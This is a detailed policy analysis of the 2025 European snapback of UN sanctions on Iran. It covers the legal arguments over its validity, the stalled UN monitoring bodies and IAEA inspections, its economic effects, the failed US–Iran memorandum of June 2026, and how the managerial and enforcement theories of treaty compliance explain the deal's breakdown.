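Russia and China sent the Council explanatory notes against a European snapback on 11 and 19 August 2025, according to a letter from Iran to the EU coordinator. After the E3 notified the Council, Iran, Russia and China wrote jointly that the notification was "null and void". In the letter, which Iran International quoted, they wrote that the Council "cannot proceed" on such a notification. According to Security Council Report (2025), they complained that the E3 had sided with the United States after it withdrew from the deal, had kept some of their own sanctions and had not exhausted the deal's remedies.

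The complaint about remedies concerns the steps in paragraph 36 of the deal. Paragraph 11 of the resolution does not mention them, and paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures. But paragraph 37 of the deal calls for a notification to describe the sender's "good-faith efforts" to exhaust the process. Russia's mission to the UN argued in its *Letter dated 11 August 2025* (2025) that the Council had made the deal binding by endorsing it and attaching it to the resolution. On that reading, a notification would not count until the sender had gone through every step in paragraph 36.

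Pickering and Luers had used a similar argument against the United States in 2020. They read paragraph 10 as encouraging participants to resolve disputes through the procedure, and as assuming that participants would at least try it. In *UN Sanctions on Iran*, published in early 2026, the lawyer Sedehi also thinks that paragraph 11 should be read together with the deal.

The State Department had a good argument that attaching the deal to the resolution did not make it legally binding. Paragraph 7(b) of the resolution orders states to comply with certain parts of Annex B, which would be pointless if everything attached were already binding. But even if the deal isn't binding, it can help interpret paragraph 11, because that paragraph takes the phrase "significant non-performance" from it. The E3 were therefore wise not to rely on paragraph 11 alone.

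In the section on "good faith efforts" in their notification, *Letter dated 28 August 2025*, the E3 wrote that the coordinator had acknowledged their complaint of 14 January 2020 the same day. After the participants extended the timeline, the Commission met on 26 February, 1 September and 16 December, and ministers met on 21 December. In a letter of 8 August, the E3 (2025) wrote that they had tried to resolve the dispute "far beyond the requisite period".

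Russia (2025) denied that the process had ever been launched, or that the Commission had met to consider the matter. Sedehi likewise writes that the Commission never convened. The meeting of 26 February 2020 is strong evidence against this. The coordinator's statement, which the E3 quote, described the meeting as a follow-up to the announcement that had extended the timeline. The statement also recorded "serious concerns" about Iran's nuclear commitments.

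Russia had a better point about how vague the procedure was. Its mission said that paragraph 36 does not specify how a complaint starts, whether the deadlines count calendar or working days, how a complaint moves from one stage to the next, or how it ends. The extension of January 2020 made this worse because it had no end date. No one announced that the Commission had finished and the ministers were taking over. The E3 also never used the Advisory Board, although paragraph 36 makes that step optional.

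Russia concluded, much less convincingly, that the participants had to fix these gaps by consensus before anyone could start the procedure. Paragraph 36 lets a participant refer an issue without anyone else's agreement. If a referral needed consensus, Iran or Russia could block the snapback, which the negotiators had designed to work without either country's consent.

The Russian standard would also defeat Iran's complaint. Iran claims to have exhausted the paragraph 36 process after the American withdrawal, and its Foreign Ministry cites a Commission meeting on 25 May 2018 and a ministerial meeting on 6 July, both held at Iran's request. But Russia's mission says the Commission has never decided to activate the mechanism for anyone.

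The E3 have also been inconsistent. As Sedehi points out, they had accused Iran of skipping the procedure. It is hard to explain why letters and meetings would be enough for the E3's complaint but not for Iran's.

The E3 also made their complaint before some of Iran's most serious breaches, such as enrichment to 60 percent. A strict reading might require a new complaint about those. But the notification compares the IAEA's figures from November 2019 with those from May 2025, and both include the uranium stock and the work at Fordow. The E3 could have notified the Council about those two breaches alone. On balance, they used the procedure enough to satisfy paragraph 37, though they left its formal end unclear.

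### Had the E3 kept their own commitments?

Iran and Russia also argued that the E3 could not punish a breach of a deal that the E3 were themselves breaking. The table compares their main accusations with the E3's answers.

| Accusation | The E3's answer |
|---|---|
| They did not protect trade with Iran from US secondary sanctions. | They kept their own sanctions lifted and set up INSTEX. |
| They did not end the remaining nuclear and missile-related sanctions on Transition Day, 18 October 2023. | Their 2025 letters do not mention it. In 2023 they cited Iran's breaches. |
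| They imposed new sanctions on Iranians, most recently on 14 October 2024. | Their 2025 letters do not mention it. |
| They supported the strikes of June 2025. | They took no part in planning or carrying them out. |

The accusation about Transition Day is the most serious, because it concerns a specific promise with a date. It is harder to call the failure to protect trade a breach, since the E3 had no power to stop American penalties. The sanctions of October 2024 were a response to Iran's missile transfers to Russia, and the deal ruled out only new nuclear-related sanctions.

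Russia based its argument on the "clean hands" doctrine, under which a party that has acted wrongly may lose the right to complain about similar wrongs. In September 2025 Russia's mission to the UN told the Council that the E3's notification therefore had "no legal or procedural force". Iran quoted a 1971 ICJ opinion about South Africa's international mandate to govern Namibia. The court held that a party that disowns or fails to fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights that come from the same relationship.

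Russia had used the same opinion against Washington in 2020. FDD replied that the court was describing the relationship between a mandatory power and the territory it governed. Even if the principle applied more widely, FDD argued, the United States had disowned only the deal and still respected the resolution.

Sedehi finds the law less favourable to Russia than its statements suggest. When states have asked the ICJ to dismiss a case at the start because the claimant had unclean hands, it has repeatedly refused, including when the United States made the argument against Iran. The court has left open whether the argument could succeed later in a case, but has treated it cautiously. Sedehi thinks Iran, Russia and China would do better to rely on good faith and reciprocity. In his view, these principles apply even to a political agreement, because the participants committed to carrying it out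 in good faith.

Reciprocity would still affect the United States and the E3 differently. The United States had disowned the deal and restored all the sanctions it had lifted. The E3 stayed in the deal, kept most of their relief in place for years after Iran began exceeding the limits, and withheld the last stage. Reciprocity would also count against Iran, which was claiming permanent relief from UN sanctions under a deal whose main limits it no longer observed.

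The E3 can also answer the clean hands argument directly with paragraph 36, which lets a dissatisfied complainant stop performing its commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both. A state that withholds some relief therefore keeps its right to notify. This answer works only if the E3 had completed the complaint procedure, so most of the clean hands argument depends on what happened in 2020.

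Russia added that Iran's breaches were lawful responses to the American withdrawal, and so could not count as significant non-performance. But the E3 needed only to believe that significant non-performance had occurred. They could cite more than 60 IAEA reports, and no one seriously claimed that their concern about uranium enriched to 60 percent was insincere.

### Did the resolution expire on 18 October 2025?

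On the planned end date, China, Iran and Russia announced in their *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025) that all provisions of Resolution 2231 had ended. They relied on the expiry clause, paragraph 8, and said that the Council had finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue.

The E3 replied in their *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) that paragraph 8 no longer existed. Under paragraph 12, the return of the old sanctions terminates paragraphs 7, 8 and 16 to 20, and the E3 said those sanctions had returned on 28 September. Paragraph 9 also supports the E3, because it cancels the expiry if the old sanctions return.

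If the E3's notification was valid, their reading of the wording is clearly right. If it was invalid, the old sanctions never returned and the resolution expired on time. The expiry date therefore gives Russia, China and Iran no separate argument, although before 18 October they could say that the relief continued under the resolution, and afterwards that it had become permanent.

### No one to rule on a notification

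Gowan and his colleagues wrote in 2020 that no person or body in the UN system could rule on whether the American notification was valid. The Security Council could have asked the ICJ for an advisory opinion, but that might have taken months, and the snapback takes 30 days. Secretary-General António Guterres said that Council members "need to interpret their own resolution".

The Council could not easily do that either. Suppose Russia had proposed in 2020 that the Council declare the American notification invalid, and had called this a procedural motion, which no one can veto. FDD explained how the United States could have stopped it with a "double veto". Washington would have objected that the motion was substantive, and the Council would have voted on that question. A permanent member can veto that vote, so the United States could have blocked a decision to treat the motion as procedural,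 and then vetoed the motion itself.

In 2025 France or the United Kingdom could have used the same method against a ruling that their notification was invalid, and Russia or China could have vetoed a ruling that it was valid. In practice, the Council's presidents, its members and the UN's staff decided the matter by what they did next.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who notified | The United States, after leaving the deal | France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed |
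| Complaint procedure | Never used | Started in January 2020, with its completion in dispute |
| Council president | Indonesia and Niger submitted no draft | South Korea submitted a draft |
| Council members | 13 rejected the notification in writing | 9 voted against keeping the sanctions lifted |
| UN Secretariat | Took no steps to restore the sanctions | Notified all member states that the sanctions had returned |
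| Afterwards | The United States withdrew its claim in 2021 | The dispute continues |

The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, had no neutral option. When it updated the UN website in 2025, Russia objected that the UN Charter forbids the Secretariat to take sides while the Council is divided. But leaving the website unchanged would have favoured Russia. In 2020 Gowan and his colleagues had similarly warned Guterres that opponents of the American claim would treat his inaction as proof that the claim had no force.

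The negotiators protected the snapback against a veto, but they left each government to decide for itself whether the snapback had been triggered. This helped the deal in 2020, when a more automatic system might have let the United States bring back all the sanctions even though it had left the deal. In 2025 the same arrangement gave Russia and China a legal argument for disregarding sanctions they had failed to prevent.

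Western governments would probably have rejected an outside judge of whether Iran's breaches were significant, because they did not want anyone to slow them down. A more modest check might have been possible, in which an official named in the resolution confirmed within a few days that the notifying state was still a participant, that it had referred a complaint and that the required days had passed. The Council had given the IAEA a similar task when it lifted the sanctions. Russia could still have disputed the official's finding, and governments would have fought over the appointment. But the check would have required a recorded start and end to the complaint procedure, which would have prevented much of the later argument about what happened in 2020.

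## What did the restored UN sanctions change?

Most Security Council members hold that the six old resolutions have again bound every UN member since 28 September 2025. The EU, the United Kingdom and other Western governments apply them, but Russia and China do not, and they have kept the UN from monitoring compliance. Inspectors still cannot find or measure Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran's economy is under heavy strain, but these problems stem mostly from the strikes of June 2025, the war that began in February 2026 and American sanctions. In June 2026 the United States and Iran made a new agreement to exchange sanctions relief for nuclear steps, but it lapsed within about two months.

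### Who applies the sanctions

The snapback had its clearest effect on European law. On 29 September 2025 the EU restored the UN measures and its own, including the ban on importing Iranian crude oil and the freeze on the central bank's assets. The United Kingdom sanctioned dozens of Iranian people and organisations. The EU would probably not have restored its own sanctions without the snapback, although the snapback did not oblige it to. Little trade was left to stop, because most of it had ended after the United States left the deal.

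Western governments have kept to this position. In November 2026 the G7 (the E3, the United States, Canada, Italy and Japan) promised to fully implement the restored sanctions, according to *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. These governments had mostly stopped selling Iran arms and missile parts long before then.

The restored UN sanctions were supposed to bind other countries too. In March 2026 the American representative told the Security Council that all UN members should now be enforcing an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on trade in missile technology, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Russia and China, the countries most likely to sell Iran advanced weapons, replied that no such duty existed because the snapback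 was invalid. The UN has not established how far other countries comply, because the two bodies that would check have never started work.

### The committee and its experts

The snapback revived the 1737 Committee, on which all 15 Council members sit, and a panel of independent experts to help it. The experts were to investigate violations, report them to the Council and recommend further action.

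The committee needs a chair, and Russia and China would not agree to appoint one. Arab News reported that by 10 September 2026 the committee had not met in the year since its return. It is supposed to report to the Council every 90 days, and that day it missed its fourth report in a row.

In March the United States held the Council's presidency and scheduled a debate on Iran in place of the missing report. Russia and China objected to the debate, but the Council voted to go ahead by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Permanent members cannot veto a procedural decision like this one, so the debate took place, but it did not get the committee working.

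The dispute over reviving the Iran committee also made it harder for the Council to run its other committees. Pakistan's delegate said in March that the split was holding up the appointment of chairs across the Council's subsidiary bodies, and suggested handling the Iran committee separately. In August the Council still had not agreed on its committee leaders for 2026 (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, The National).

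Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members for the panel of experts, but the Council had to approve them by consensus and never did. The panel's one-year mandate was due to expire on 27 September 2026, and the United States drafted a resolution to extend it for another year. The Council voted on the draft on 17 September.

| Vote on extending the panel | Members |
|---|---|
| In favour | 11 |
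| Against | China, Russia |
| Abstaining | Pakistan, Somalia |

Russia and China defeated the draft with their vetoes, though they had less support than a year earlier, when Pakistan voted with them to keep the sanctions lifted. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that both countries again argued that all UN measures against Iran had ended under the nuclear deal. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, suspected another motive and said the experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners (AP, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Without a working panel, the UN has no findings of its own that could confirm or refute her claim.

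The reversed vote in Resolution 2231 applied only to the return of the sanctions. Choosing a chair, appointing the expert panel and renewing its mandate followed the Council's ordinary rules, under which Russia or China could block each step. In 2015 the negotiators could have given the panel a mandate that lasted as long as the sanctions, and let the Secretary-General appoint its members without the Council's approval. Russia and China might have refused, although they had already made a larger concession by giving up their veto over the return of the sanctions.

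France, which held the Council's presidency in September, said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. One model is the team that monitors sanctions on North Korea, which a group of governments set up after a Russian veto in March 2024 ended the work of the UN's experts. A similar team for Iran could include the E3 and the United States. It could publish evidence of arms shipments or front companies, but Russia and China would find its reports easier to dismiss than those of a UN panel.

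### Inspectors and the missing uranium

Iran's relations with the IAEA also worsened after the snapback, but most of the damage came earlier or had other causes.

| Date | Event | Link to the snapback |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | Inspections stop when the strikes begin, the IAEA withdraws its inspectors after the strikes end, and Iran suspends cooperation by law | None, since all of this came before the E3's notification |
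| September 2025 | Iran says it will suspend the Cairo arrangement on inspections | Direct, since Iran acted in response to the sanctions' return |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran ends the arrangement | Partial, since the IAEA Board passed a critical resolution the same day |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel start a new war | No clear link |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board refers Iran to the Security Council | None in law, since the referral rests on a finding of June 2025 |

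The IAEA may therefore have lost the Cairo arrangement because of the snapback. The arrangement mattered because it set out procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared sites, but Iran still wanted to negotiate access to the bombed plants. Perhaps those talks would have succeeded if the E3 had waited, though any agreement would still have had to last through the war five months later.

Iran did not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although its officials had hinted it might. Two days before the sanctions returned, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would stay, Davenport reports. In November 2026 the IAEA was still reporting on Iran's safeguards agreement under the treaty.

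The agency knows little about Iran's nuclear material. Before the June 2025 strikes, it inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, but since then it has had no access to the bombed enrichment plants. Its inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. They cannot say where Iran keeps its 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports. The agency believes, but cannot verify, that more than 200 kilograms of the 60 percent material remains at one site.

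The IAEA has also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. In November 2026 the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

In the same November report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, the agency concludes that it cannot rule out the diversion of nuclear material. It does not conclude that Iran has diverted any. Grossi had warned Iran in January that he would have to take this position unless Iran provided information on the damaged sites and let inspectors check it.

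Iran blames the attacks for the impasse. It told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iranian officials also accuse the United States and Israel of using the agency's findings as cover for war. The timing of the attacks gives them some grounds for suspicion. Israel attacked in June 2025 a day after the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the 2026 war began a day after the agency reported new activity near bombed sites. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* reports that President Trump said on 4 September 2026 that American forces might soon hit Pickaxe, a fortified mountain site near Natanz. The US State Department then offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, and Iran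 said the reward could tempt inspectors to spy.

Locetta answered that inspectors had worked throughout the war in Ukraine, which she called a worse war zone. Her comparison addresses the inspectors' physical safety, but not Iran's fear that their findings will help its enemies choose targets. Iran has also used access as a bargaining tool. Grossi said in September that Iran had told the agency it would not cooperate until the wider political talks produced some agreement. Both the threat of attack and Iran's bargaining obstruct inspections, and lifting the UN sanctions alone would not end either.

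### The referral of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the Board of Governors voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Board had found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025 for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, but it needed a further resolution to report that breach to the Council, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The referral therefore concerns old, undeclared work, although the missing stockpile made it more urgent.

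Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's Foreign Ministry called the resolution "fundamentally irrelevant" and argued that any failure to comply resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which came before them, but they are a better explanation for the lack of access since then.

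In 2006 a referral led to six resolutions in four years, because Russia and China voted for them. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation on conflict, called the new referral "an exercise in futility", since both countries would block further measures (AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)). The E3 had also already used their strongest penalty at the UN by restoring the old sanctions. The only remaining threat there was new sanctions, which would need Russian and Chinese consent.

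At the Board's next meeting, on 19 November, the E3 and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling" and again demanded access to the bombed sites (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

### How much economic harm came from the snapback

The restored UN sanctions do not ban Iranian oil exports, so most of Iran's economic losses must come from other measures or from the snapback's effect on confidence.

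| Pressure | Since | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| American secondary sanctions | 2018 | Oil sales, banking and shipping worldwide |
| Restored UN sanctions | September 2025 | Arms, nuclear and missile goods, listed firms |
| Restored EU sanctions | September 2025 | Europe's remaining trade and banking links with Iran |
| War damage | June 2025, and again from February 2026 | Industry, transport and energy |
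| American naval blockade | 2026 | Trade through Iranian ports |

The fall of Iran's currency is the best evidence that the UN sanctions had a separate effect. The rial fell to about 1.1 million to the dollar as the sanctions returned, a record low at the time. Iranians who expected shortages or isolation had a reason to buy dollars. But many also feared another Israeli attack, so the fall had more than one cause.

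After February 2026, the effect of the snapback is impossible to isolate. Iran told the Security Council that the attacks had hit industrial plants, airports, transport networks and energy installations, and that the blockade was depriving civilians of food and medicine, according to Tehran Times' *Iran calls on US to end aggression, lift maritime blockade*. Iran has an interest in stressing the damage, but bombed factories and blocked ports would hurt any economy much more than a renewed arms embargo.

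Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz also disrupts its own trade. The strait is the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and about a fifth of the world's oil supply passed through it before the war. In the week to 18 November 2026, shipping there was about 65 percent below its pre-war level, according to figures quoted by the Bulgarian newspaper Standart.

The US Treasury has continued to pursue the networks Iran uses to get around American sanctions. On 23 November it blacklisted 30 exchange houses, front companies and their helpers. It identified about $14.7 billion in financial activity between January 2025 and August 2026 that might be linked to Iran's "shadow banking", the chain of foreign companies that handle payments for sanctioned Iranian firms (Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026)). That averages about $735 million a month.

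This figure does not measure the snapback's effect, because it combines nine months before the snapback with eleven months after it, without a monthly breakdown, and covers only the payments the Treasury identified. It suggests that Iran kept finding foreign intermediaries, including companies in Dubai, Hong Kong and Turkey. According to the Israeli news site Davar, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that Iran's economy was sinking and its leaders were panicking, but he runs the campaign meant to cause this and has an interest in saying it is working.

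A cleaner test of the UN sanctions' effect would need countries that traded heavily with Iran and ignored American sanctions but obeyed the UN's. China, the obvious large trading partner that has defied American pressure, also rejects the UN sanctions. The snapback probably did some harm by weakening the rial and making banks and shippers more cautious, but it was a minor cause of Iran's economic trouble in 2026.

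### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that day. The heaviest fighting wound down with a ceasefire in April. On 14 June President Trump, Vice President JD Vance and the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, electronically signed a memorandum of understanding. Three days later an American official read its 14 points to reporters, and CNN published them (Treene, Liptak and Salem, *US releases official agreement with Iran*).

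| When | The United States would | Iran would |
|---|---|---|
| On signing | Stop fighting, start lifting its blockade, and waive sanctions on oil exports and related banking, insurance and transport | Stop fighting and try to give commercial ships safe passage through Hormuz, free for 60 days |
| Within 30 days | End the blockade, in step with the return of shipping | Clear mines and other obstacles |
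| During talks on a final deal | Impose no new sanctions, send no more forces to the region, and release frozen funds | Keep its nuclear programme as it was |
| In the final deal, due within 60 days | End all sanctions on an agreed schedule | At a minimum, dilute its enriched uranium in Iran under IAEA supervision |

The memorandum also promised a plan worth at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction. It left the question of future enrichment to the talks.

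American officials said the United States would at first waive sanctions, not permanently end them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). One official compared the relief to "a dial" that Washington could turn up as Iran's behaviour improved. This was more gradual than the relief of January 2016, when most sanctions ended or lapsed on a single day.

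Unlike the 2015 deal, the memorandum gave Iran its first relief without a verified nuclear step. The oil waivers were due on signing, in exchange for a ceasefire and an open strait. Anyone tracking ships could see whether Iran was complying, so this exchange needed no inspectors. Verified dilution of the uranium was to come later, on a schedule the two sides still had to negotiate. Under Point 13, nuclear talks would start only once both sides had begun to carry out the ceasefire, the reopening of the strait and the early relief.

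Both sides could also reverse their first steps quickly. A president could cancel the waivers in a day, as Trump had shown in 2018, and Iran could close the strait again. Closing the strait would directly hurt the United States and its partners, and Iran had lacked such a response under the 2015 deal. The memorandum provided for a joint mechanism to monitor compliance, but did not specify who would decide whether a breach had occurred or how large a response could be.

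The snapback complicated the promise of a final settlement. In point 7 of the memorandum, the United States promised to end all sanctions on Iran, including those imposed by the Security Council, but it cannot repeal the Council's resolutions alone. France and the United Kingdom were not parties to the memorandum, yet either could veto the resolution needed to end the UN sanctions. The snapback's most lasting effect may be that it gives these two countries a say in a negotiation from which the United States had largely excluded them.

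The nuclear part of the agreement was never tested. The United States had issued the sanctions waivers by 23 June (The Irish Times, *US waives Iran sanctions as oil prices drop after progress on talks*, 2026). But the two sides were exchanging strikes again shortly after signing, and by 3 August mediators were trying to revive the agreement. A day earlier, Trump had called off a major attack, saying Iran had agreed to open the strait (ANI, *Mediators Seek to Revive US-Iran Deal, Open Hormuz for 60 Days*, 2026). The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final deal, and by 10 September Washington had revoked the oil waivers.

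The agreement broke down over the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Its wording had made that dispute possible. Iran promised only its "best efforts" on safe passage, and the 60-day limit on free passage implied that Iran might charge ships afterwards. The two sides had also postponed deciding who would manage the strait in future. Iran has since demanded that ships use a route it designates and coordinate with its armed forces, while the US Navy escorts ships that refuse.

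### Talks since September 2026

In late September, American and Iranian negotiators in New York explored a phased agreement in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the United States would lift its blockade (The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026)). Iran offered to reopen the strait within a week if Washington also released frozen assets and waived sanctions on oil sales. Trump said he had rejected the offer, according to Naharnet's *Officials say mediators still working with Iran and US on possible deal* (2026).

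They disagreed mainly about the order of steps. Under one proposal, Iran would reopen the strait, then the United States would end the blockade, and sanctions relief would come last. A regional official said Washington also wanted nuclear concessions, including the return of inspectors (AP's *Mediators working to broker US-Iran deal, but major hurdles remain* (2026)). By early November, Qatari mediators were discussing a version in which sanctions relief would accompany the reopening and nuclear talks would come later, according to a diplomat quoted in *Qatari mediators arrive back in Tehran for talks with Iranian negotiators* (Magid, 2026).

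Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi still wanted the United States to go first. In an interview published on 20 November, he proposed that the United States carry out its commitments on one day and Iran reopen the strait and start talks the next. He said the gap could be as short as two hours. A shorter gap would reduce what the United States risked by moving first, but it did not accept the plan.

On 1 December Trump said that the United States no longer needed a peace agreement with Iran, although Qatar was still trying to restart the talks. Three days later Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, replied that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Iran's seven conditions were fully met (Sputnik's *Iran Will Not Make Concessions to US on Opening Strait of Hormuz* (2026)).

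## How do theories of treaty compliance explain the breakdown?

In May 2018 the United States began restoring sanctions on Iran, although inspectors had found that Iran was within its uranium limits. A year later Iran began to exceed those limits. Two theories of why governments keep or break agreements each explain part of this. The managerial theory, which favours talk over punishment, fits the small disputes of 2016 and 2017. The enforcement theory fits the American exit better, because leaving carried no penalty. Iran's breaches also involved a problem of assurance, because a threat does not deter a country that expects to be punished even if it complies.

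### The managerial theory

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally tend to keep their agreements. They admit that no one can prove this, but they consider the rival assumption, that states do so only when it suits them, equally untestable. They ask, for example, how anyone would weigh Iraq's respect for Turkey's border against its invasion of Kuwait. They prefer their own assumption because it draws attention to the routine work of maintaining an agreement. Officials rarely have time to reconsider the pros and cons of every commitment, so they usually follow the rule.

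Chayes and Chayes argue that deliberate violation is rare. Most apparent breaches come from vague wording, a state's limited capacity to do what it promised, or the time that large changes take. An accused state can offer these as defences, which the other parties examine in meetings and in public until the state must either obey the rule or openly defy it. Chayes and Chayes call this process "jawboning". Formal penalties play little part because they are costly and hard to organise, and their effect is doubtful.

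Their main example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built this one 700 kilometres from the nearest border and said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States raised the matter for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States had not relied on talk alone, however, since it had made progress on future arms agreements depend on the outcome.

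### Where talk was enough

The heavy-water dispute of 2016 fits this theory closely. The two sides read an ambiguous number differently, inspectors measured a small excess, and Iran shipped it out without a formal complaint. The Joint Commission's rulings on unrecoverable uranium fit too, because Chayes and Chayes note that agreements last longer when a body can interpret them as circumstances change, without a formal amendment.

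Their idea of limited capacity also applies to sanctions relief. Many agreements bind states but aim to change what private companies do. A government can promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions, for instance, but power stations have to make the cuts. Similarly, the United States and the EU could legalize trade with Iran, but they could not make banks lend. After 2018, the E3 were trying to keep the deal alive, so their failure to replace the lost trade was also mostly due to limited capacity.

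Mallard and Sabet suggest that the dispute resolution mechanism may at least have given Iran and the Europeans a cooling-off period. *Non-Compliance and Nuclear Disarmament*, a book chapter written before the 2025 snapback, goes much further and credits European payment channels and China's purchases of Iranian oil with bringing the United States back to negotiations in 2021. That is hard to accept, because the E3's own channel completed only one transaction and Joe Biden had promised to rejoin the deal before he was elected.

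The managerial theory explains the American exit less well. The United States had the capacity to keep waiving its sanctions, and President Trump did not claim that a vague clause allowed him to stop. Chayes and Chayes allow for such cases. They expect most parties to keep complying after someone else defects, but warn that an agreement might collapse after a "particularly egregious violation by a major player". In this case, the other participants stayed and Iran kept to its uranium limits for another year, but then the deal began to collapse.

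The theory is little help in preventing such a violation, because it relies on states' discomfort at openly defying a rule. Chayes and Chayes thought even a powerful state would feel that discomfort. In 2018 the Trump administration accepted it, and its allies' regret did not change the decision.

### The enforcement theory

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but doubt this shows that punishment is unimportant. They suggest that governments comply so often because they mostly sign agreements that require little of them, just as a school orchestra that rehearses less may still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music.

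In their view, what matters is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. No one can observe that alternative, so they suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or from the earlier trend. By either measure the deal was deep for Iran, which gave up almost all of its enriched uranium gas after years of adding to the stock.

Downs and colleagues explain the link between depth and punishment with a model of two countries that cut tariffs. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by keeping its own tariffs while the other cuts. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their worked example, both countries start with tariffs of 100 percent.

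| Agreed tariff cut | Punishment needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | The other country withdraws its cuts for two periods |
| About 37 percent | The other country withdraws its cuts permanently |
| More than about 37 percent | No punishment in the model is enough |

The exact percentages depend on the assumptions, but the example illustrates two general points. A deeper agreement needs a heavier punishment, and some agreements are so deep that no available punishment can enforce them. The penalty must also be at least as large as the violator's gain from cheating, whatever the harm to the victim, so a penalty that seems fair can still be too weak.

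Their historical evidence includes the Washington Naval Treaty, signed after the First World War. Two American aircraft carriers were each about 36,000 tons, over the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced. Vague wording cannot explain these overruns, and no penalty followed.

The agreements of the late 1980s and early 1990s that eliminated or cut American and Soviet missiles are hard for the theory to explain, because they were deep but had no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the cuts may have departed less than they appear to from what the Soviet Union would have done anyway. This may be true, but it exposes a weakness in the theory, because its defenders can always say that an agreement that succeeded without penalties was shallower than it looked.

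Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. For decades, captains ignored limits on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea because no one could measure the discharges. From 1978 new tankers had to have separate ballast tanks, and nearly all complied. Chayes and Chayes stress that port officials could easily see the tanks. Downs and colleagues add that officials could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The rule worked because officials could both detect a breach and penalize it.

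Everyone could see that the United States had restored its sanctions on Iran, so better monitoring would not have helped. The nuclear deal did not penalize the United States for leaving. Leaving also became more attractive when a president took office who placed little value on Iran's nuclear limits.

Downs and colleagues suggest why governments leave such gaps. In trade agreements, leaders expect that they will sometimes want to break the rules to please a domestic industry, so they agree to penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to accept when they want to break the rules themselves. If American negotiators thought the same way, they had a reason to refuse any penalty on the United States.

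The enforcement theory also has difficulty explaining Iran's conduct. Iran broke its limits in July 2019 even though any of the E3 could still have penalized it by starting the snapback.

### When compliance brings punishment too

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that a threat also contains a promise. A guard who warns an intruder not to take another step must also convince him that he won't be shot if he stops, because otherwise the intruder has no reason to stop.

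The political scientist Reid Pauly has applied this idea to attempts to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. According to the publisher's summary of his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), coercion by strong states works only about a third of the time, and it often fails because targets fear they will be punished even if they comply. In an interview on the podcast Trending Globally, he said that a threatened government asks whether it will suffer if it gives in, as well as if it refuses.

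A simple formula combines the two questions. Let P be the cost of the punishment, p the chance that a breach brings it, and a the chance that compliance brings it anyway. Breaking the rule has an expected cost of pP and keeping it has an expected cost of aP. The threat therefore deters only by the difference:

(p − a)P

The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. Suppose breaking the rule is worth 50 to the country under threat, so it complies only if deterrence is above 50.

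| Situation | p | a | P | Deterrence | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance is safe | 0.9 | 0 | 100 | 90 | Yes |
| Compliance is often punished | 0.9 | 0.6 | 100 | 30 | No |
| The threat becomes certain | 1.0 | 0.6 | 100 | 40 | No |
| The punishment doubles | 0.9 | 0.6 | 200 | 60 | Yes |
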